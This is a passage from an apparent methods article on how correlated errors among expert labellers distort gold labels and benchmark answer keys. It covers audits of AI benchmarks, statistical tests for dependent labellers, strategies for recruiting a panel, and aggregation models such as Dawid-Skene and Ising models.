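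Suppose the person who wrote the gold labels in the trap example falls for every trap and gets all the ordinary items right. On the 20 traps in the pilot, the panel's wrong answers match the gold labels and count as correct. Each expert appears to be wrong on only 20 of the 200 items, which is 90% accuracy. Each pair makes about 2.2 joint errors, when 2 would be expected if their errors were independent. The measured error correlation is 0.01 instead of 0.44.

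If a new expert learned from the corrected edition, avoids every trap, and does as well as the others on ordinary items, they will be right 90% of the time but score 80% because the gold labels are faulty. A project that drops low scorers would lose the one member who could have exposed the problem.

Kim and colleagues used one language model's answers as the key for marking other models. This overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because wrong answers that matched the key counted as right. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, which got no credit for correct answers to questions the marking model had wrong. Accuracy was overstated most for models from the same company or family as the marking model.

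The remedy is to take gold labels from outcomes, such as a biopsy, a formally checked proof or a resolved forecast. Outcome data can have gaps too. Doctors biopsy the nodules that look suspicious, so a cancer that every radiologist overlooks isn't biopsied and may enter the gold set as a healthy scan. The lung-cancer experiment with novices dealt with this by following up benign scans for three years. When outcomes are too expensive to get for every gold item, it's better to get them for 50 items and treat the rest as provisional than to have 200 items labelled only by the panel's colleagues.

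### What audits of expert-checked benchmarks found

Benchmarks for AI models depend on expert-checked answer keys, and recent audits give some idea of how many mistakes experts miss. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024), in *FrontierMath*, report that expert mathematicians reviewed every problem in their set of very hard mathematics problems, and that second reviews of a random subsample found errors in about 1 in 20. In May 2026, Epoch AI said in a notice on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. By the June release, described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, that share had risen to 42%, with 135 problems corrected and 12 removed.

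The 5% and the 42% are not quite comparable, because the dataset changed between the two reviews. Still, the gap is so large that the second human reviewers probably missed most of the errors. Anyone who had judged the answer key by how rarely reviewers objected to it would have been far too confident in it.

SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix faults in real software. According to OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, three expert engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems, and 500 were kept. OpenAI later audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers examining each one. At least 59.4% of the 138 had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, even if the other 362 were all sound.

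Every flaw that survives a review is one that all the reviewers missed, however independent they were, so the surviving flaws don't show that the three original reviewers shared a blind spot. Suppose half of a set of problems are flawed, and the project drops any problem to which a reviewer objects. If three reviewers each miss 58% of the flaws, independently, then 16% of the problems they keep will be flawed. If they all miss the same 20%, the figure is 17%. To tell careless reviewers from careful ones with a shared blind spot, we'd need each reviewer's separate verdicts on problems known to be flawed, which neither company's account includes.

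The audits are more useful as a guide to finding bad gold labels. Epoch AI used a different kind of reviewer, and OpenAI examined questions that a capable model kept failing. A third approach is to check answers against published research. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* reports one such check by FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, which found that 29% of the benchmark's text-only chemistry and biology answers conflicted directly with peer-reviewed evidence. Each of these methods misses some errors. A model that has learned the same mistake as the person who wrote the answer key will give the expected answer, so the faulty item won't be flagged. Both may have learned the mistake from the literature, in which case checking the literature could miss it too.

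### What the labels can reveal without gold items

When a project has no trusted gold items, statisticians can use several methods to look for dependence in the labels alone. These methods work best when only some of the experts share a cause of error.

The simplest measure is how often the panel splits. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) proposes comparing this rate with how often independent experts of a given accuracy would disagree. Three independent experts who are each right with probability $p$ split on a fraction $1-p^3-(1-p)^3$ of items, which is 48% for 80% accuracy. Three experts in the trap example split on only 27% of items, so anyone who knew their true accuracy would notice that they agree more often than independent experts would.

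The check requires an estimate of the experts' accuracy. Three independent experts who are each right 90% of the time also split on 27% of items. Faulty gold labels of the kind described above would make the trap experts look 90% accurate, so their rate of disagreement would exactly match the rate expected from independent experts.

Sasahara and colleagues warn that differences in item difficulty or in the experts' accuracy can also make splits rarer, so the comparison needs to allow for both. Dependence can even make splits more common. In one of their examples, four advisers who are each right 70% of the time, with an error correlation of 0.37, split two against two on 40% of items, compared with the 26% expected if their errors were independent. Sasahara and colleagues have tested the check only on simulated panels.

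Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues (2015), in *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers*, look for the particular experts who are dependent. Code the two labels as +1 and −1, and let $r_{AB}$ be the covariance between A's and B's labels. If the experts are conditionally independent, each covariance is the product of one number for each expert, $r_{AB} = v_Av_B$, where $v$ is larger for more accurate experts. For any four of them it follows that

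$$r_{AB}\,r_{CD} = r_{AC}\,r_{BD},$$

since both sides equal $v_Av_Bv_Cv_D$. A mismatch means that some pair agrees more than accuracy alone can explain.

For example, if four experts are each right 80% of the time on both labels, and the labels are equally common, every pair has a covariance of 0.36. Suppose A and B learned from the same textbook, which raises their covariance to 0.60. The left side becomes 0.216, while the right side is still 0.130. With four experts, the organiser can't tell whether A and B are the dependent pair or C and D are, because the same covariances would arise if A and B were more accurate and C and D had something in common. Adding a fifth expert resolves the ambiguity. The equation requires at least four experts, so the method can't be used on smaller panels.

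Jaffe and colleagues add up such mismatches for every pair. They tested the method on 124 programs that look for cancer mutations, using data with known true answers, and high totals reliably identified the programs whose errors were dependent. In simulations with 20 labellers, the method worked well when no more than about six belonged to the same dependent group.

In *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners*, Corrada-Emmanuel, Pantridge and colleagues (2020) test whether experts err independently, without knowing the correct answers, by checking whether estimates of their accuracy are consistent. Three experts choosing between two labels can produce eight patterns of votes. If their errors are independent, the frequencies of these patterns determine how common each label is and how accurate each expert is on each label. Four experts form four trios, and each trio gives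 its own estimates. If A's estimated accuracy is 85% in the trio with B and C but 93% in the trio with B and D, errors are not independent in at least one of those trios.

Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues conjecture that the converse is also true, so four consistent trios would prove that the errors are uncorrelated. They support this with experiments but no proof, and the trap example seems to be a counterexample. If the two labels are equally common and the traps affect both equally, all four trios are identical. Each then gives an estimated accuracy of 90%, although the true accuracy is 80% and the error correlation is 0.44. The equation of Jaffe and colleagues also balances, because all the covariances are equal.

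Latent-class models, which include the Dawid-Skene model, have the same problem. They treat the true label as a hidden variable and find the error rates that make the observed votes most probable. Jaffe and colleagues add a second hidden layer, in which several experts may take their answers from one unobserved "teacher". But if all the experts have the same teacher, nothing in the votes distinguishes the teacher's answer from the truth. The Dawid-Skene model can be fitted to three experts from the trap example so that it reproduces their votes exactly, and the fitted model describes them as independent and 90% accurate. Extending those estimates to five experts barely reveals the mistake.

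| Five experts, 1,000 items | Trap example | Independent, 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 599 | 595 |
| 4–1 | 313 | 326 |
| 3–2 | 88 | 79 |

Telling these apart would take several thousand items, and a better statistical test would not remove the underlying problem. If the traps were replaced with items so easy that everyone gets them right, and the other 90% were left unchanged, the experts would be right 90% of the time and would share mistakes only by chance. Yet their votes would be exactly the same as in the trap example, for a panel of any size and any number of items. Labels alone cannot reveal an error that everyone shares, because the same labels would appear if everyone had been right.

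These tests are still useful when panel members have different backgrounds, because two people who learned from the same textbook will then stand out from the rest. If the panel is five graduates of one programme, finding no shared errors is very weak evidence that they err independently.

### Randomising the suspected cause

Joint errors on gold items show that experts err together, but not why. Kim and colleagues used regression to find what predicted shared errors among models. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. Regression can't establish which of these features causes the shared errors, and a panel of five experts has far too few pairs to run one. If the suspected cause is an AI tool or a guideline, a project can test it by withholding the tool or guideline at random.

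When experts use an AI tool, a computer can decide for each gold item whether the whole panel sees the tool's suggestion. Suppose, as in the earlier chatbot example, that experts are right 80% of the time on their own, the AI is right 90% of the time, and each expert copies half the suggestions they see. A pair then makes 9 joint errors on 200 items with suggestions and 8 on 200 items without them. The totals are similar because the tool removes many scattered mistakes while adding shared ones, so counting joint errors alone would miss its effect. The error correlation rises from 0 to 0.18, but 200 items in each condition are too few to measure that change reliably.

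Concentrating on items where the AI is known to be wrong is much more efficient. With 100 of these, and suggestions shown on a random half, both experts will make the AI's mistake on about 18 of the 50 items where they see its suggestion and on 2 of the 50 where they don't. In the earlier trial, the family physicians made many of the assistant's mistakes without seeing its advice, so the items without suggestions are an essential comparison. The project should also include many items on which the AI is right. Otherwise the experts will soon learn to ignore it, and the pilot will understate its influence on ordinary work.

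A project without gold items can still compare how often experts choose the AI's label when they can see it and when they can't. The difference measures how much seeing the label influences their choices, but not whether it makes them less accurate.

Guidelines are harder to withhold because experts can't be made to forget one they have read. Researchers therefore have to choose at random which experts get which version before the work starts. A project could give six of twelve paediatricians a guideline that states the maximum dose and the other six a version without that sentence, then compare the two groups on items where the dose matters. If the sentence is wrong and people rely on it, the same wrong dose will recur in the first group and not in the second. Twelve experts form 66 pairs, but the evidence comes from only twelve people, so a modest difference could reflect which experts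 were assigned to each group by chance.

If joint errors are equally common with and without the tool or the sentence, the experts probably share something that the experiment didn't vary. The obvious candidate is schooling, which no project can assign at random. The nearest substitute is to have experts who trained elsewhere label the same items, though they will also differ from the first group in other ways.

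## Choosing experts and organising their work so that their errors differ

Once a pilot has shown which experts err together, an organiser can recruit people who err differently or change how the existing panel works. This section discusses recruitment first because some shared mistakes remain whatever procedure the panel follows.

### Whom to add next

Suppose a panel has two radiologists and money for a third. The obvious choice is the most accurate candidate, but in 1978 Robin Hogarth showed that a less accurate candidate who differs more from the other two can improve the panel's average by more. His formula, which Broomell and Budescu restate, uses two quantities. An expert's validity is the correlation between their judgments and the true values, and $\bar v$ is the average validity on the panel. The average correlation between two members' judgments is $\bar r$. If all judgments have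 the same variance, the mean of $J$ experts has validity

$$V = \frac{\sqrt{J}\,\bar v}{\sqrt{1+(J-1)\,\bar r}}.$$

Two radiologists who each have a validity of 0.6, and whose judgments correlate at 0.8, have a mean with validity 0.63. A third just like them raises it to 0.64. A third with a validity of only 0.5, whose judgments correlate at 0.4 with theirs, raises it to 0.68. (Unlike the Clemen-Winkler formula, this one takes the correlation between judgments, because $\bar v$ already allows for the agreement that comes from being right.)

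Adding a less accurate expert can improve a group's average more than adding a more accurate one, if the less accurate expert's errors are less correlated with the group's. If two experts each have an error variance of 1 and their errors correlate at 0.6, their mean has an error variance of $(1+1+2\times0.6)/4 = 0.80$. Adding a third expert of the same kind lowers the variance of the mean to 0.73, while adding an independent expert with a variance of 1.5 lowers it to $(1+1+1.2+1.5)/9 = 0.52$. The independent expert is the better choice at any variance below 3.4. An expert with a variance of 1.5 is also the better choice without being fully independent, if their errors correlate with each of the others' at less than 0.39.

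Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014) go further in *When Is a Crowd Wise?*, concluding that the best judge to add is the one who differs most from the rest, ideally with a negative correlation. They compare the choice to hedging a financial portfolio. Specialists who see the same scans are unlikely to have negatively correlated errors, so in practice the organiser looks for the lowest positive correlation. Neither calculation above would reveal that every radiologist reads tumours 3 millimetres too wide. To discover that the panel needs someone without this shared error, the organiser has to compare the readings with the true widths.

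Hogarth's rule applies to averages, and voting works differently. In the trap example, an outdated textbook misleads its readers on 10% of items. Suppose outsiders who never read it join the vote. Each outsider is right on 75% of items, traps included, compared with 80% for the readers, and errs independently of everyone else.

| Panel of three | Majority right, all items | Majority right, trap items | Unanimous verdicts that are wrong |
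|---|---|---|---|
| Three readers | 86.9% | 0% | 1 in 7 |
| Two readers, one outsider | 84.4% | 0% | 1 in 20 |
| One reader, two outsiders | 86.3% | 56% | 1 in 37 |
| Three outsiders | 84.4% | 84% | 1 in 28 |

One outsider can't outvote two readers, so if the project only counts votes, the panel still gets every trap wrong and its overall accuracy falls slightly. But most traps now end in a split vote, and split votes are no longer more reliable than unanimous ones, as they were with three readers. They are right 71% of the time, compared with 95% for unanimous votes, so reviewing them becomes worthwhile.

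### How much accuracy to give up

The best balance between accuracy and difference depends on the size of the panel. *Optimal Forecasting Groups* models several types of forecaster, where members of a type are equally accurate and resemble one another more than they resemble other types. The most accurate type should be in the majority in a small group, but the type whose members are least alike should dominate a large one.

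Suppose specialists have an error variance of 1 and their errors correlate at 0.3, while generalists have a variance of 2 and their errors correlate at 0.05. Errors are uncorrelated between the two types. The best panel of five then has three specialists and two generalists, and the best panel of nine has four specialists and five generalists. In a very large panel, only about one member in four should be a specialist, because individual errors average out and almost all the remaining error is shared. *The Composition of Optimally Wise Crowds* finds that diversity trades off linearly against accuracy in large groups.

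So in an average of three to five experts, the more accurate kind should usually be the majority. But in the table above, correcting the traps by vote required two outsiders out of three. An organiser who can't give outsiders the majority should either average the experts' probabilities or have someone review the cases where they disagree.

Another approach is to rank candidates by their record and keep the best few. Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2012), in *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*, tested this on about 31,700 estimates from laboratory studies and 28,000 forecasts by professional economists. Averaging the top three to six judges was consistently more accurate than following the top judge, and at least as accurate as averaging everyone. To show the risk of relying on one top judge, they cite Sung Won Sohn, who was the most accurate of roughly 50 economists in late 2005 but whose forecasts of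 growth and inflation for the next half-year ranked 34th and 32nd.

This strategy ignores correlation, which matters less when picking six people from 50 economists than when picking three from the same hospital. It also depends on a sound record, since faulty gold labels can give the lowest score to the one expert who avoids the traps. *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds* proposes scoring judges by what they contribute relative to the group. With 1,233 judges forecasting almost 200 events, weighting judges by contribution gave better results than weighting them by their own accuracy. A labelling project could do something similar by leaving out each expert in turn and checking whether the panel's accuracy on gold items falls. However, the gain in that study came from people who consistently outperformed the crowd, so it isn't evidence that differences between experts help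 in themselves.

Adding more experts also helps only up to a point. Marginal Revolution's *What is optimal group size for solving hard problems?* (2018) quotes an abstract by Galesic, Barkoczi and Katsikopoulos, who argue that smaller groups can outperform larger ones when most tasks are easy but most members get the few hard ones wrong. If experts are right 80% of the time on 70% of the items and 40% of the time on the rest, majority voting is most accurate with nine experts, at 76.6%, while a very large panel would be right on 70%.

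### The dispute over diversity and ability

Lu Hong and Scott Page (2004) made the much stronger claim that a randomly chosen group of problem-solvers can beat a group of the best ones. If that held for labelling, a project could recruit labellers for variety rather than accuracy.

The main support for choosing experts whose errors differ is a computer simulation that Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) repeated in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*. The problem is a loop of 2,000 points, each with a random height from 1 to 100 that stands for the quality of an answer. Each solver has three numbers between 1 and 12, tries jumps of those lengths, and moves whenever the new point is higher. When one solver gets stuck, the next continues from that point, and they take turns until none of them can find a higher one. Nine random solvers beat the nine best individuals in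 97.6% of 1,000 runs, though by a small margin (an average height of 94.8 against 92.5). The best solvers tended to have the same numbers, so they got stuck in the same places.

Most of the dispute is about a theorem that Hong and Page also offered. Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, argues that the theorem, once its errors are fixed, adds little to its assumptions. It assumes that the best individual sometimes fails and that the whole pool together never does, so it follows easily that the pool wins. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) makes the same criticism. Thompson also reran the simulation with groups chosen to be as diverse as possible. They did worse than the median random group, so she credits randomness rather than diversity. *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* rejects most of her criticism but finds her point about randomness valuable.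 Grim and colleagues reply that some diverse groups regularly beat random ones.

On a random landscape, the best solver for one problem is just lucky and may do badly on the next. When Grim and colleagues made neighbouring points similar in height, ability carried over from one problem to another, and groups of experts typically beat more diverse groups. This finding is more useful for labelling. Radiology looks more like the smoother landscape, since someone who read last month's scans well will probably read this month's well too.

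There is a further difference that I think matters more than the theorem — or would, if labelling panels worked by relay. <br>

Solvers in the simulation can see how good each answer is, so when one member finds a better one, the whole group moves to it. Members of a labelling panel can't see this, so if one paediatrician in five knows the corrected dose, the other four can outvote them. The simulation fits tasks where a good answer is easy to recognise once found, such as a proof that a computer can check, much better than it fits a vote on two chatbot answers.

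### Which differences change errors

Visible differences between people are a weak guide to whether their errors will differ. University of Michigan's *Diversity only marginally boosts accuracy of group’s predictions* describes a study of nine judgment tasks, such as predicting football scores. Socially diverse crowds of eight were sometimes more accurate than homogeneous ones, but usually by a small margin. Pescetelli, Rutherford and Rahwan, in *Multi-trait diversity of online groups improves geo-political forecasting accuracy*, report that the benefit of diversity depends on group size. Neither result concerns specialists labelling items in their own field.

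Choosing experts with different schooling is the natural remedy for errors shared through an outdated textbook, but the evidence for it is mostly indirect. In *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, from Duke's Fuqua School of Business, Jack Soll explains that getting estimates on both sides of the truth requires people with different perspectives, information and training. His explanation gives a reason to expect an effect but doesn't measure one. In the Broomell-Budescu model, even opposite priorities made little difference when the cues were closely correlated. An organiser should therefore recruit for a known difference, such as which edition people learned from, and use gold items to check that it changes their mistakes.

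Experts recruited from different countries can interpret the same question differently. In *WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026), annotators inferred facts about a speaker from a short text in eleven languages. A remark about driving suggests an adult in some countries, but in others teenagers may drive, so annotators who disagree about that remark may both be right. Recruiting abroad also doesn't guarantee different errors. American and British colleges of obstetricians both supported the early deliveries that a trial later called into question.

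More data support mixing specialities, though the studies rarely separate the effect of the mixture from that of having more people. *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2019) found that groups of non-specialists outperformed individual specialists on cases in the specialist's own field. *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* (Kurvers, de Zoete and colleagues, 2018) drew groups at random from 13 chiropractors and radiologists who had read 300 spinal X-rays. Majority decisions beat the groups' average member overall, but with three or five readers the gain in detecting abnormalities was not statistically significant. The paper also cites earlier work in which groups beat their best member only when the members were similarly accurate, which is a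 reason not to add a much weaker speciality just for variety.

Some specialists make different errors because they see different evidence. In *The Diagnostic Yield of the Multidisciplinary Discussion in Patients With COVID-19 Pneumonia*, a lung specialist was right in 20 of 27 cases, a radiologist in 20 of 26, and the two together in 21 of 26. A pathologist alone was right in 25 of 27, and all three together in 25 of 26. Most of the improvement came from adding the pathologist, who did almost as well without the other two.

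Giving experts different evidence lowers their error correlation, but that alone doesn't make the panel more accurate. Suppose two measurements of a tumour have independent errors with variance 1, and each radiologist adds private noise with variance 0.2. If both radiologists average both measurements, their errors correlate at 0.71 and the mean of their estimates has an error variance of 0.60. If each sees a different measurement, the correlation falls to zero but the variance of the mean is still 0.60, because each radiologist is less accurate. Separating the measurements does help detect a bad one, since the radiologists will then disagree. Greater accuracy requires new evidence, such as a second scan.

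The clearest evidence that experts who use different methods make different errors comes from comparing people with AI systems. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) combined physicians' diagnoses of 2,133 written cases with those of five language models, which are now old. An individual physician listed the right diagnosis 30% to 38% of the time when a model missed it, and a model listed it 31% to 51% of the time when the physician missed it. Adding even the weakest model, which was less accurate than the average physician, generally improved a group slightly.

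Those figures imply an error correlation of roughly 0.3 between a physician and a model, so their errors were far from independent. The answer key came from the cases' authors and a panel of experts, so a mistake that the profession shares would not have been counted as an error. Still, the study supports making an AI system a separate member of an expert panel instead of letting it advise all the other members. One AI member is enough to start with, because different AI products may not err independently.

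### Blind first labels and delayed suggestions

Changing how experts work is often cheaper than replacing them. The table below gives invented but plausible figures for a panel of three labelling 10,000 items at 111 dollars an hour. The basic labelling costs about 280,000 dollars.

| Measure | Extra work | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Blind first labels | None | None |
| AI suggestion after the first label | One minute per expert per item | $55,500 |
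| AI-free expert on a random tenth of the items | 1,000 items, five minutes each | $9,250 |
| Reviewer who looks for mistakes in the guideline | 40 hours | $4,440 |
| Outcome checks | 60 items, one hour each | $6,660 |

In blind labelling, nobody sees a colleague's answer before giving their own. Davis-Stober and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment by Lorenz and colleagues as evidence that people who see others' predictions make more similar predictions themselves, and that the group's accuracy can suffer. Blinding rules out discussion before labelling, but the project can record the first labels and then hold a discussion to catch slips and misread instructions. Blinding does not remove causes of shared error that act earlier, such as the misleading evidence in the Mayfield case.

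The same order works for AI suggestions. The expert gives a label, sees the suggestion, and then gives a final label. Tsuchiya and Baba used this order in their experiment, and Gao and colleagues also had annotators judge independently before anyone considered a model's output. Withholding AI help altogether would lose gains like those made by the lung-cancer novices who used it during the test.

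People probably defer less once they have committed to an answer. According to Mannes and colleagues, people who have formed their own estimate typically move about 30% of the way toward another person's advice. If the five radiologists in the earlier tumour example gave an equally accurate AI system that much weight, their error correlation would be 0.16 and their average would have an error variance of 0.19. That is slightly better than the 0.20 they achieve unaided, and much better than the 0.30 they would get by weighting the AI's estimates and their own equally. But people may treat an AI system differently from a human adviser, and participants in Tsuchiya and Baba's study still relied too much on advisers who agreed, even after giving their own answers first.

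The project should therefore keep both labels. The first set shows what the experts thought on their own, and comparing it with the second shows how much the suggestion changed their answers. This method fails if experts rush the first label because they expect help with the second, or if they ask a chatbot before giving either.

### AI-free experts

To find mistakes that AI assistance has spread through a panel, a project can give a random share of the items to an additional expert who works without AI. A computer should choose the items, since experts left to choose would probably keep the hard ones for the chatbot. (Withholding AI at random from the whole panel is a test of cause, whereas this is a continuing check on the labels.)

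Suppose all three panel members copy a chatbot that is wrong on 10% of two-choice items, and an extra expert who works without AI is right 80% of the time, independently of the chatbot. On 1,000 items, the panel makes 100 unanimous mistakes, and the extra expert dissents on 80 of them. The expert also dissents wrongly on 180 of the other 900. Someone then has to settle 260 disagreements to find 80 mistakes, which is laborious but far less work than rechecking all 1,000 items. If the expert would have made the chatbot's mistakes anyway, as many of the family physicians did, the check finds fewer of them.

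It finds almost nothing if the expert consults a chatbot anyway. Time-tracking software can't detect phone use, and supervised sessions are expensive. A cheaper precaution is to mix in 20 items on which popular chatbots are known to give the wrong answer. In the earlier example, an unaided expert would give that answer on about 4 of the 20, and someone who secretly consulted the chatbot half the time would give it on about 12. If everyone who gave it nine or more times were questioned, that would include about 1 in 100 honest experts and miss about 1 in 18 copiers. The items need replacing as the chatbots change, and a high count should prompt a conversation rather than dismissal, because the expert may have learned the same mistake elsewhere.

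### A reviewer for the guideline and checks by outcome

The person who confirms the sources for the guideline's factual sentences can also test each sentence by looking for an item that would get the wrong label if the sentence were followed. It helps if this reviewer did not train with the people who wrote the guideline.

Support for this is indirect. Gao and colleagues had language experts study real examples, with a language model helping to spot patterns, and then revise a vague guideline. Under the revision, a sentence like "This is a vegetarian restaurant" no longer counted as a sign that the speaker was vegetarian. On a sample weighted toward doubtful cases, agreement between old and new labels for the speaker's gender was above 0.9 in Japanese and Italian, where 1 is perfect, but below 0.1 in English and Chinese. Revising a guideline can evidently change many labels, but the study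 does not establish that the new ones are closer to the truth. A reviewer can also fail by sharing the authors' beliefs, or by raising trivial objections to justify the fee.

Outcomes are the only check here that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, and a project needs few of them to discover that unanimity is unreliable. In the trap example, one in six of the five-person panel's unanimous verdicts is wrong, so checking 20 of them against outcomes gives a 97% chance of finding at least one mistake. If the experts erred independently, that chance would be about 2%. For the panel whose guideline was wrong on 5% of items, one unanimous verdict in 17 is wrong, and it takes 60 checks to reach the same 97% chance.

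The project must draw these items at random from the unanimous ones. Gao and colleagues had a senior expert audit random items as well as review disagreements between annotators and the model. Only the random audit can catch a mistake that both made. Outcome checks fail when outcomes exist only for items that somebody already suspected, as with biopsies, or when they arrive years later. Many preference labels have no outcome at all. The project can then check a factual claim in the answers, such as the dose, but not whether the preferred answer was better.

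## Combining labels from experts who are not independent

Even a carefully recruited panel will make some correlated errors, so the rule for combining its labels has to account for them. Majority voting does not, and its standard replacement, the Dawid-Skene model, can make the problem worse.

### The Dawid-Skene model step by step

Dawid and Skene proposed their model in the 1970s as a way to estimate both the true labels and each expert's reliability without gold items. It describes each expert by a confusion matrix, a table of how often that expert gives each label for each true label. One radiologist might call 95% of benign scans benign but only 60% of malignant scans malignant. The estimation has four steps:

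1. Give every item a provisional label, usually the majority's.
2. Treat the provisional labels as true, and count how often each expert gave each label. This fills in the confusion matrices. Count how common each true label is as well.
3. Use the matrices to calculate the probability of each possible label for each item.
4. Replace the provisional labels with these probabilities, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

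Step 3 relies on conditional independence. For a yes-or-no question, it adds up one term per expert:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{yes}\mid L_1,\dots,L_J)}{P(\text{no}\mid L_1,\dots,L_J)}=\log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}+\sum_{j=1}^{J}\log\frac{P(L_j\mid\text{yes})}{P(L_j\mid\text{no})},$$

where $\pi$ is the share of items whose true label is yes. A yes from an expert who is right 80% of the time on both labels adds $\log 4 = 1.39$, and a no subtracts the same amount. For an expert who is right 95% of the time, the figure is 2.94.

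This weighting helps when experts differ in skill and err independently. If one expert is right 95% of the time and two are right 70% of the time, a majority vote is right 88.9% of the time. The two weaker experts have a combined weight of 1.69, less than the best expert's weight, so the weighted vote always follows the best expert and is right 95% of the time.

### Why copying looks like skill

When no items have known correct labels, a model has to estimate each expert's reliability from agreement, which can mislead when experts share errors. *Max-MIG* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with medical images labelled by 5 experts from hospital A, 50 from hospital B and 5 from hospital C. Each hospital has one senior expert. The seniors err independently, but juniors who trained under the same senior make highly correlated mistakes. Majority voting and any method that assumes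 independent errors therefore lean toward hospital B.

The same thing can happen on a panel of five. Suppose three members come from hospital B, always give the same label, and are right 70% of the time. The other two come from A and C, err independently, and are each right 90% of the time. The majority label in step 1 is always hospital B's, so in step 2 B's experts appear to be right 100% of the time and the other two only 66%. Step 3 returns hospital B's labels again, so the procedure stops with labels that are right 70% of the time. If hospital B had one vote instead of three, the majority would be right 93.6% of the time.

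A better starting point than the majority vote would not fix this, because the procedure searches for the estimates that make the recorded labels most probable. Here the mistaken estimates make the labels about 2.7 times as probable per item as the true accuracies do. The model assumes that experts err independently, and independent experts who are right 70% of the time would not agree on every item. Their agreement fits the model only if their estimated accuracies are nearly perfect.

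Cao and colleagues prove a more extreme version. One expert is always right, a second flips a coin, and 99 others copy the second. Likelihood-based methods then prefer a useless classifier, which gives every item a 50% chance of either label, to a perfect one. The useless classifier can give the recorded labels a probability of ¼ per item, while the perfect one can give them at most $2^{-100}$. (Cao and colleagues put the first figure at ½, which overlooks the items where the honest expert disagrees with the copiers, but the conclusion is the same.)

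### A case where the verdict flips

Dependence can change the verdict even if the organiser knows every expert's accuracy. Experts A and B, each right 80% of the time, say yes. Expert C, who is right 85% of the time, says no. Yes and no are equally common. If all three err independently, the odds in favour of yes are

$$\frac{0.8}{0.2}\times\frac{0.8}{0.2}\times\frac{0.15}{0.85}=2.82,$$

which is a probability of 74%. If B merely repeats A, B's label adds nothing, so one factor of 4 drops out. The odds fall to 0.71 and the probability of yes to 41%, so the better label is now no.

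Most real pairs are in between. If we again treat the error correlation as the fraction of items on which B copies A, the more probable label changes from yes to no at a correlation of 0.55. In the trap example, a pilot with 200 gold items could only narrow the correlation to between about 0.29 and 0.60. Over that range, the probability of yes falls from 58% to 49%. The pilot can't determine which label is more probable, but it shows that 74% is too high, and the item should go to a reviewer.

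### One vote per source

The remedy that needs the least data uses only the inventory of what the experts share. The organiser groups experts who share a source, takes the majority label within each group, and counts that label as one vote.

In *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing*, Traganitis and Giannakis (2021) use a similar step against annotators who cooperate to sabotage a dataset. They identify suspects from the pattern of agreement rates, combine the suspects' labels into one, and treat it as a single annotator's. For the detection to work, the number of honest annotators must exceed the square of the number of possible labels. A yes-or-no question therefore needs at least five honest annotators, so a panel of five meets the requirement only if all of them are honest. An organiser who already knows which experts trained together can skip the detection.

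Wrongly grouping independent experts usually does less harm than failing to group experts who are not independent. Suppose five experts are each right 80% of the time, and the organiser suspects that three of them share a source.

| | Five separate votes | Three suspects share one vote |
|---|---|---|
| All five err independently | 94.2% | 92.7% |
| The three always give the same label | 80.0% | 89.6% |

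The panel loses 1.5 percentage points if the organiser groups experts on a wrong suspicion of copying, and 9.6 if the organiser ignores a correct one. Grouping is therefore the better choice in this example unless the organiser thinks the chance of copying is below about 14%.

The method fails if all the experts belong to one group, because that leaves only one vote to count. It also works badly when the causes of correlation overlap. If A and B share a textbook while B and C share a chatbot, there's no natural way to divide the three into groups.

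### Models that estimate the correlation

With labels on many items, statistical models can estimate how experts depend on one another instead of relying on the organiser's groups. One such model, EBCC (enhanced Bayesian classifier combination), divides each true label into several subtypes and uses them to model the correlation between workers (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2020, *Exploiting Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks with Latent Worker/Task Correlation Information*). Malignant scans, for example, might divide into those showing large ragged nodules, which everyone recognises, and those showing small smooth ones, which two of the five radiologists tend to miss. Those two err together because they struggle with the same subtype. Of the twelve earlier methods that Wu and colleagues compare, EBCC is the only one that models correlation between workers.

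EBCC finds the subtypes from the labels alone, so it works best when some experts recognise a subtype that the others miss. Like any method that uses only labels, it can't detect the traps in the trap example, because they mislead every expert.

Wu and colleagues' method is a neural network that learns from a graph linking workers to the items they labelled. They report that it outperforms existing methods on 13 crowdsourcing datasets, but it needs the true labels for some of the items. It also starts by scoring each worker on agreement with the majority, the same signal that causes errors in the Dawid-Skene model. However, random starting scores work nearly as well on most of the datasets.

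### Ising models

Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, describe dependence between each pair of judges directly. They borrow from physics, where the Ising model describes how neighbouring atoms in a magnet tend to line up. Code a judge's vote $J_j$ as 1 for yes and 0 for no. For items whose true label is $y$, the probability of a set of votes is proportional to

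$$\exp\Bigl(\sum_j h_j^{(y)}J_j+\sum_{j<k}W_{jk}^{(y)}J_jJ_k\Bigr).$$

The number $h_j^{(y)}$ controls how readily judge $j$ says yes. The coupling $W_{jk}^{(y)}$ is positive if judges $j$ and $k$ say yes together more often than their separate tendencies would produce, and negative if less often. If all couplings are zero, the judges are conditionally independent.

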